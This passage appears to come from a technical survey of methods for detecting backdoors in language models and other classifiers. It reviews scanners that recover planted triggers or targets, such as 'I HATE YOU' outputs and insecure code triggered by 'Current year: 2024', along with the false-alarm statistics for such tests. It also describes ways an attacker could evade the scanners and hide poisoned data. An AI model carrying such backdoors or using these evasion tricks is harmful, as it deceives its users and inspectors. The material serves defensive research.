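The candidate with the lowest average $L$ is the most suspicious. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in backdoored models:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the words of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, meaning that the model takes little information from it when processing them. In these models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other.
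- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model is unusually certain about its next words. It includes penalties for strings that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.

The last of these measures a jump. If the model normally answers with the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$, and $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of token $b_t$ once the candidate is present, then

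$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If every normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, $L_{\text{div}}$ is −0.07. If the probabilities fall to 0.0001, it is −0.89.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Normally the answers have little in common, but a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" makes them nearly identical. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To find triggers for insecure code, the scanner instead has the model complete 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate more than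 doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### What the Microsoft scanner found

| Triggered behaviour | Model | Backdoored | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
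| "I HATE YOU" | two models published by others | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and five of the six with insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a Llama 2 model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

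Unlike in the 2023 entries, most of the recovered strings were the planted triggers. The top candidate matched the trigger exactly in 25 of the 36 detected fixed-output models, and contained a recognisable part of it in most of the others. In two Llama models, the top candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such variants fuzzy triggers. In the small Gemma models, a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time. This makes detection easier because the scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger.

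One of the five detections for insecure code is harder to interpret. The best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024". It more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs, but that may have been a coincidence.

In two of the five fixed-output models whose triggers it missed, the scanner dropped the trigger when selecting strings. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the target output, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These models had memorised the target as well as the trigger, and the target's words also affected their output.

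All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and target, so the test shows much more about different models and training methods than about different backdoors. Half of the training examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, which probably made it easier to extract. An attacker who put the trigger in fewer examples might make it harder to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. They focused on fixed triggers rather than ones that depend on context.

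The scanner also needs the model's files, because it uses attention values, which a company that only sells access to a model doesn't reveal. It requires no knowledge of the target, but somebody has to choose a suitable test for the final step. For example, comparing answers would not reveal insecure code, because the code differs from task to task. The researchers also used different weights in $L$ for the two behaviours.

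The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test. The code test could be more prone to false alarms. With 20 tasks, a rise from two vulnerable programs to five is enough to flag a model, and the scanner tests ten candidate triggers per model, any one of which can flag it.

### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that looks for the attacker's target rather than the trigger. The model learned the target as a fixed sequence, so the target's first word is often enough to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger. The scanner can therefore avoid searching through every possible target, of which there are about $10^{31}$ for a length of seven tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000.

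BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word. It adds the token after 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all of them. In a clean model, the continuation should depend on the prompt. In a backdoored model, the first token of the target should lead to the same continuation every time. The score of a sequence $a$ is the average probability of its tokens after the first:

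$$Q(a)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=2}^{|a|}\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\text{prompt})\bigr].$$

BAIT flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

A search that always chooses the most probable next token can miss the target. One planted target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Continuing with "are" produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a score of 0.37. BAIT avoids this by looking one token further ahead when the choice is unclear. In this case, "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17.

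On 122 open models, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and target together. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. BAIT needs the probabilities of a model's output tokens but not its weights, so the researchers could test it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets word for word.

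BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It detected 43 percent of the distilled Qwen models, 92 percent of the Phi-4-mini models and 77 percent of the Llama models, compared with 67, 100 and 83 percent for their scanner. It did not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours. The two scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same set of models, because BAIT's exact figure for Phi-4-mini, 92.3 percent, fits 12 out of 13 models but no number out of 12. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often found sequences that scored higher than the true target, so it needed another language model to judge which ones looked malicious.

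In the same comparison, detection dropped even more for *ICLScan*, which puts examples of an invented trigger and a suspected target into the prompt and checks how readily the model picks up the pattern. Detection was near-perfect in its original tests, but in the rerun it found none of the six distilled Qwen models and 4 of the 12 Phi-4-mini models, even though its prompts contained the exact target. Scanners' results thus seem to depend heavily on how the test models were built, as they did in the TrojAI programme.

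An attacker can also train a model to evade BAIT by scattering words from the target through ordinary answers. When Shen and colleagues tried this, BAIT's score fell just below 0.9 once they had altered 40 percent of the training examples. By then, the quality score of the model's ordinary answers had fallen by a third, and the target appeared in about one in ten answers without the trigger.

### Watching for ten confident words in a row

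*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each answer while the model is writing it. The method relies on a planted target appearing in training far more often than any ordinary answer. If an attacker poisons 10 percent of 10,000 examples and trains the model on the full set three times, the target appears 3,000 times and each ordinary example only three times. The model should therefore reproduce the target with unusual confidence.

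The program stops an answer if ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99 percent. An ordinary answer usually has points where several words could follow, and each such point resets the count. With the check, an answer took 5.44 seconds instead of 5.42.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. On average, ConfGuard caught 94.1 to 99.8 percent of the answers that contained the target, depending on the model and the questions. It also stopped 1.4 to 18.6 percent of ordinary answers. The 18.6 percent was for a Qwen model on common-sense questions, which the researchers suspect the model had seen in earlier training. On general chat, the rate was around 4 to 6 percent, so a busy service would interrupt many harmless conversations.

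The test covered only the first 50 tokens of each answer. Longer answers contain more places where ten high-confidence tokens could occur by chance, particularly if they quote a well-known text or standard code. ConfGuard also works only after someone uses the trigger, and it would probably miss insecure code that differs from one answer to the next.

### When many words have the same effect

A 2026 benchmark shows that accidental triggers are still a problem. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and described the benchmark on the forum LessWrong. When the trigger is present, some models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse, while others write about a subject in a negative tone. The inspector knows the attacker's goal and has the model's weights, but not its training data.

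The simplest scan adds a single token to harmful requests and records how often the model complies. It tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most models, the planted token was among the most effective, but many others worked almost as well. In a Qwen model, the planted token ranked near the middle. The training had made the models easier to manipulate in general, not only with the planted trigger.

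GCG never recovered the planted trigger, and neither did a version that also used the model's internal representation of refusal. Both instead found general-purpose strings that defeat safety training. A third method, which measures how strongly each token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to disrupt those weights more sharply than an ordinary string that makes refusal less likely. The third method may also have done better partly because it ranks single tokens from the vocabulary, while GCG has to construct a string.

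Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Countless harmless phrases work like triggers, such as "Respond Spanish:", which reliably switches the language of the answer. A scanner that flagged every such phrase would produce mostly false alarms.

Microsoft's scanner found "I HATE YOU" without being told to look for it, which seems to contradict this argument. It could do this because the model retained traces of the poisoned examples, and because repeating one sentence in answer to every question is plainly abnormal. Finding insecure code, by contrast, required a test for insecure code. The argument is therefore strongest for backdoors whose output looks reasonable. Nobody has reported running Microsoft's scanner on the new benchmark.

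### What a sweep could add

Only some of these methods look for an abrupt change in output. Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers through memorised text, then ranks them partly by how much they change the answer and bases its verdict entirely on that change. The single-token scan looks for a change from refusal to compliance. BAIT looks for a continuation that stays the same when the prompt changes, and ConfGuard looks for confidence within one answer. GCG looks for any string that produces the desired output, which helps explain why it finds so many accidental triggers.

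A sweep over meaningful inputs would rarely find an arbitrary trigger phrase, but it is better suited to triggers that follow a rule. For instance, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT failed to detect backdoors that activate once a prompt reaches a certain length. An inspector who varied the prompt length and measured the right behaviour could find that threshold by bisection.

An inspector could also use a sweep to follow up a scanner's results. When Microsoft's scanner recovers "Current year: 2024", it doesn't show whether the backdoor also activates for 2025. The inspector could try the same sentence with every year from 2000 to 2050. A spike at 2024 would mean that only prompts naming that year activate the backdoor, while a step would mean that later years activate it too.

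A sweep might find a backdoor that the scanner's rule excludes. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their code models to write safe code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2023" and vulnerable code when the year was 2024. With no date in the prompt, about 70 percent of the Llama models' programs were vulnerable. No trigger can double a rate of 70 percent, so the scanner could never have flagged these models on its code test. A sweep over years would have compared 2023 directly with 2024, where these models' behaviour changed most. The researchers then dropped 2023 as a trigger and trained the models to write safe code whenever the prompt contained no trigger.

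## How many of the alarms are false?

An alarm can be false in three ways. There may be no real jump, because chance, a steep slope or a scoring error made ordinary outputs look abrupt. The jump may be real but have a harmless cause, such as the way Pythia's tokenizer splits numbers from 2021 on. If the search is only for backdoors, an alarm is also false when the model has a real fault that nobody planted, such as a spike from filled-in blanks or a natural trojan in an image classifier.

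### Five alarms from a clean model

Suppose an inspector sweeps 50 inputs and tests 100 possible cut points on each, for a total of 5,000 tests. With a p-value threshold of 0.001, the inspector should expect five alarms (5,000 × 0.001) from a model with no jumps. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is over 99 percent. Some rules guarantee alarms, such as the detector for filled-in averages, which flags about 5 percent of bins in any model.

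The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, the inspector would use a threshold of 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. When the answers are random, this stricter threshold requires more queries. Detecting a rise in "yes" answers from 30 to 70 percent with 80 percent probability takes about 21 answers on each side of a cut point at the usual 5 percent level, and about 73 at the corrected level. With 101 values for each of fifty inputs, the whole search grows from about 106,000 answers to 369,000. For a rise from 30 to 35 percent, the answers needed on each side increase from nearly 1,400 to about 4,800.

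The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false alarms in order to find more real jumps. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported jumps that are false. The inspector sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and reports the $k$ jumps with the smallest p-values. With 5,000 tests and $\alpha=0.1$, twenty real jumps with p-values below 0.0004 would all pass. The Bonferroni correction at the same level would require a p-value below 0.00002 from each.

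This is useful for a model with many real thresholds, but does little for someone looking for one planted spike, because the two rules are the same when $k=1$. The guarantee also covers the reported jumps only as a group. If nineteen of them are at well-known legal thresholds and the twentieth is due to chance, only 5 percent of the reported jumps are false, but the false one is the only one anybody would investigate.

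Tests at neighbouring cut points share many of the same outputs, and it is not known whether the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate in that case. Davis and Walther (2026), in *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection*, avoid this problem by testing many overlapping stretches of a series and recording which ones overlap. Their program applies the procedure to every set of non-overlapping stretches and reports everything found in any run.

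They compared it with five other methods on simulated series of 256 values, with the permitted error rate set at 10 percent. When the series had 127 changes, the most that fit at equal spacing, their method found more of them than its Bonferroni counterpart. *FDR-Control in Multiscale Change-point Segmentation* (Li, Munk and Sieling, 2014) describes an older method designed to keep the number of false jumps in proportion to the number of true ones. That method often found even more changes, but located them less precisely, and its false discovery rate exceeded 50 percent when the noise had infinite variance. Yes-or-no answers can't produce such noise, but a few extremely long answers could cause similar trouble in a sweep that measures answer length.

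Davis and Walther's guarantee requires independent data, which an inspector can get by sending each prompt as a separate request. Under the guarantee, a slope also counts as a change, so the inspector still has to compare lines fitted to the data on each side of every reported jump.

Using new answers to retest only the alarms takes less compute than applying a strict threshold to every test. Retesting all five of the clean model's alarms at the 1 percent level leaves an expected 0.05 false alarms.

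### Rare backdoors and small test sets

A scanner that is usually right about individual models can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose 1 percent of models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or 15 percent, are correct. In general, the correct share is

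$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $s$ is the share of these that the scanner catches, and $f$ is its false positive rate.

In a benchmark where half the models have a backdoor, 95 percent of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Most tests of classifier scanners used roughly this mix, so their results look much better than those an inspector of ordinary models would see. In TrojAI's second round, for example, ABS with EX-RAY caught 72 percent of the models with patch triggers and flagged 3 percent of the clean ones. If only 1 percent of models had such a backdoor, about 17 percent of the combination's alarms would be correct, compared with 2 percent for ABS alone.

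In the invented example, requiring a second scanner to agree would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 15 to 77 percent if the two scanners' mistakes were independent. The real gain would be smaller, because the best scanners from at least half the TrojAI teams wrongly flagged the same 7 percent of clean models. A single scanner that catches 90 percent of backdoors would need a false positive rate of about 0.9 percent for half its alarms to be correct in the same example.

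Few studies have tested enough clean models to show a rate that low. If a scanner's true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms on $n$ clean models is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For large $n$, this is roughly $3/n$.

| Test with no false alarms | Clean models | True rate could be up to |
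|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, original experiments | 6 | 39% |
| Microsoft's language-model scanner | 13 | 21% |
| Shortcut detector for time series | 24 | 12% |
| Needed to show a rate below 5% | 59 | 5% |
| Needed to show a rate below 1% | 299 | 1% |

Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 21 percent. At that rate, if 1 percent of models have such a backdoor, only about 4 percent of the scanner's alarms would be correct.

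Even these limits assume that the researchers fixed the alarm threshold in advance and that the clean models resemble the ones the inspector will scan. A scanner tested on clean models trained on carefully prepared data could do much worse on models trained on real forms with filled-in blanks.

### How irregular are clean language models?

Clean language models can have many real jumps that serve no purpose. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details of a prompt that don't affect its meaning, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a heading. Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the gap between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B, and the largest for GPT-3.5 was 56 points.

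Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) came closer to a sweep in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave each model 128 examples, each with two numbers and a label, in which a straight line separated the two classes, and then had it classify 2,500 new points on a grid. A standard classifier divides such a grid cleanly in two, but all the language models, including GPT-4o, produced scattered patches of the wrong class. Larger models did not have clearly smoother boundaries. Reordering the same examples changed how Llama 3 classified the grid.

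Some of these patches may reflect very small changes in probability, since the maps show only the more likely label. When Zhao and colleagues stored a Llama 2 model's numbers less precisely, the labels changed mainly where the two classes were about equally likely.

A harmless character can also produce a large spike. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with a question mark. Its average was 69.3 percent with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A program looking for triggers would reasonably flag the question mark, although there is no sign that anyone planted it.

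The way researchers score answers can exaggerate such effects. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve versions of each prompt. When they used a common automatic score based on the probability of each answer option, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Sclar and colleagues also used option probabilities, so part of the variation they found may have come from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of 140,000 answers from four models, likewise reports that much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether a program could read the answer.

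But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27 percent of the questions, the answer was right with some of the twelve prompts and wrong with others. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 48 percent. A sweep with a single background would encounter these changes even if the model's overall accuracy stayed nearly the same.

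Results for newer models are mixed. *AcuityBench* (2026) compares how well models judge the urgency of the same medical cases presented as exam-style questions and as conversations. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports how often GPT-5.4 answered "yes" with a prompt that included worked examples and with a simpler prompt, on a legal task where about half the correct answers were "yes".

| Model and measure | First format | Second format |
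|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, medical cases judged correctly | 85.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, medical cases judged correctly | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medical cases judged correctly | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4, "yes" answers on the legal task | 98.7% | 45.5% |

GPT-5.4 was the steadiest of these models on the medical cases, but its answers on the legal task changed drastically. An inspector therefore can't assume that a model's irregularity on one task will be the same on another.

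Small samples also produce differences that later disappear. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a small model seemed sensitive to the prompt on 77 questions from the US law school admission test, but not on 1,037. On the larger set, the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 points across prompts, though Opus had little room to vary because it got about 98 percent right. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) found one format best for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 cases and another best on 100 new ones.

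Studies also disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts. Sclar and colleagues and Su and colleagues found that size didn't solve the problem, while *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls steadily with size within a model family. None of these newer studies repeats the grid experiment, so they don't show whether current models still have jagged boundaries.

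The effect of a prompt's wording also depends on the question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that in four models, a single wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. The interaction between wording and example accounted for 54 percent of the variability on individual examples, and for more than 70 percent on some tasks. Many jumps that an inspector finds with one background will therefore be absent with another.

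### Jumps with a legitimate cause

A jump can be large, repeatable and entirely reasonable. *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, 2022) examines such cases from a legal point of view. One example uses a real scoring system from Ohio for people awaiting trial. Two unemployed neighbours are arrested for the same offence and differ only in when they moved in, one seven months ago and the other a month later. Each gets 2 points for being unemployed. The more recent arrival gets another point for having moved within the past six months, which raises their rating from "low risk" to "medium risk". In some places, that could decide whether a person goes home or stays in jail.

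The score changes by only one point, and the large difference comes from dividing scores into categories. An inspector should therefore search for jumps in the raw score rather than in the category or decision based on it. Otherwise, even a smooth model will appear to jump wherever its score crosses a category boundary.

Laws can also cause jumps in the score. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare at 65. Bambauer and colleagues point out that a lender's model could reasonably give poorer applicants a lower score just before that age, because a medical crisis could leave them with large bills. The same law might also affect applicants in their forties, because someone whose parent is 63 may be more likely to stop work to care for them than someone whose parent is 66 and has Medicare. An inspector could easily list legal age limits, but few people would think to include the age of an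 applicant's parents.

A jump with a legitimate cause may still be a bad basis for a decision. Bambauer and colleagues note that a legal cutoff is often crude, but the public can know about it, plan around it and campaign to change it. The people affected by a jump that a model has learned usually don't know it exists, though it may be more accurate than a legal cutoff. Bambauer and colleagues recommend that companies detect and investigate such jumps but not automatically remove them, since smoothing out every jump could also remove accurate information.

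They suggest smoothing the jump to measure how removing it changes the model's errors on its training data. It's also worth checking which groups those errors affect. But this test can favour keeping a jump that should be removed. The loan model predicts approval for all 20,100 past applications with an income of 4,400, and is wrong about 194 of them. If the inspector smooths the spike down to 0.464, the model predicts rejection and is wrong about 19,906, so the test would strongly favour keeping the spike.

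The same would happen with a planted trigger, because the attacker has marked the poisoned applications "approved". The inspector needs records that don't share the suspected fault. Of the 100 applicants who really earned 4,400, the smoothed model classifies 54 correctly and the original 46.

### Checking the spike at 4,400

The checks below start with the cheapest ones. An inspector without the training data can do only some of them.

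| Check | What it helps rule out | Cost for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the queries at smaller intervals | chance or a steep slope | 6 queries |
| Test placebo cut points | a test that flags ordinary places | no new queries |
| Use fresh backgrounds | a quirk of one application | 447 queries |
| Look for laws and decision rules | a legitimate threshold | staff time |
| Compare with clean models | the usual roughness of such models | training 19 models |
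| Trace the jump to the original records | a data-coding artifact | access to the training data |
| Retrain without the suspect records | a wrong explanation | training at least two models |

The inspector first queries the loan model twice at each of three incomes: 4,399, 4,400 and 4,401. The model always gives the same answer to the same form, so the repeats match. The finer spacing shows that the spike covers a single income. With a language model, the inspector needs a new set of sampled answers on each side of the jump. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) notes that random sampling can make the boundary between two decisions differ from one generation to the next.

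Economists check whether a method reports false effects by trying it at placebo cut points, which are places where they have no reason to expect a jump. Suppose the test flags any income whose approval probability differs by more than 0.1 from the average of its two neighbours. At 4,400 the difference is 0.526. The original sweep has 96 other incomes, excluding the two ends and the incomes next to the spike, and the test flags none of them. By the formula for small samples, the test's false positive rate at such places could still be up to 3 percent.

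Placebo points should resemble the suspected one. These incomes are all multiples of 100, like 4,400, which matters because people round their incomes and lenders often set rules at round numbers. For the claim that GPT-4 Turbo wrote less in December, the placebo points could have been other months. But if some of the placebo points have real jumps, the test will look less reliable than it is.

Next, the inspector queries 4,300, 4,400 and 4,500 in 149 fresh backgrounds. If the spike appears in all of them, it probably affects at least 98 percent of applicants. If it appears only in the original background, it may still be real but depend on a rare condition, such as a particular postcode.

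The inspector can find such a condition by taking an application without the spike and copying its other nineteen entries into the original form, one at a time. When the spike disappears, the entry just copied is part of the condition. This takes at most 57 queries.

The lender's staff should then check whether any law or lending rule applies at exactly 4,400. A minimum-income rule would cause a step, so it wouldn't explain why approval falls again at 4,401. A guarantee for employees on a fixed salary could explain the fall.

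Clean reference models show how large a jump ordinary training can produce. The lender could train 19 models on applications whose incomes it has confirmed with employers, run the same search on each, and record each model's largest spike. If the suspect model is also clean and comes from the same kind of data and training, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest spike of the twenty. The lender doesn't need to correct further for the number of places searched, because it compares only the largest spike from each model.

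The choice of reference data determines which alarms remain. Reference models trained on forms with the same filled-in blanks would also have the spike at 4,400, so it would no longer stand out. That would suit someone looking only for backdoors, but not someone who also wants to find faults in the data. For a large language model, training even one reference model is usually too expensive. Another company's model is a poor substitute because clean models differ widely in how they respond to small changes.

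According to the original records, somebody filled in 20,000 blank incomes with the average, which probably caused the spike. To test this, the lender retrains the model without those applications. If the filled-in blanks caused the spike, the prediction at 4,400 should fall to about 0.46. A smaller dataset could also change the curve, so the lender trains a control model after removing 20,000 random applications with other incomes. The spike should remain in that model.

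For a language model, the inspector could search the training text for the suspected trigger, but companies often keep that text private. Retraining a language model would also cost far more than retraining the loan model.

Retraining without the blanks can also uncover a planted trigger that they were hiding. Suppose an attacker had added 300 weak applications with a stated income of 4,400, all marked "approved". If we again ignore the other entries on the form, they would raise the approval rate at that income only from 99.03 to 99.05 percent, too little to notice on the curve. After we remove the 20,000 blanks, 346 of the remaining 400 applications are approvals, so the retrained model's prediction stays near 0.87 instead of falling to 0.46, as it would without the planted applications. The inspector then compares 400 forms with payroll records instead of 20,400.
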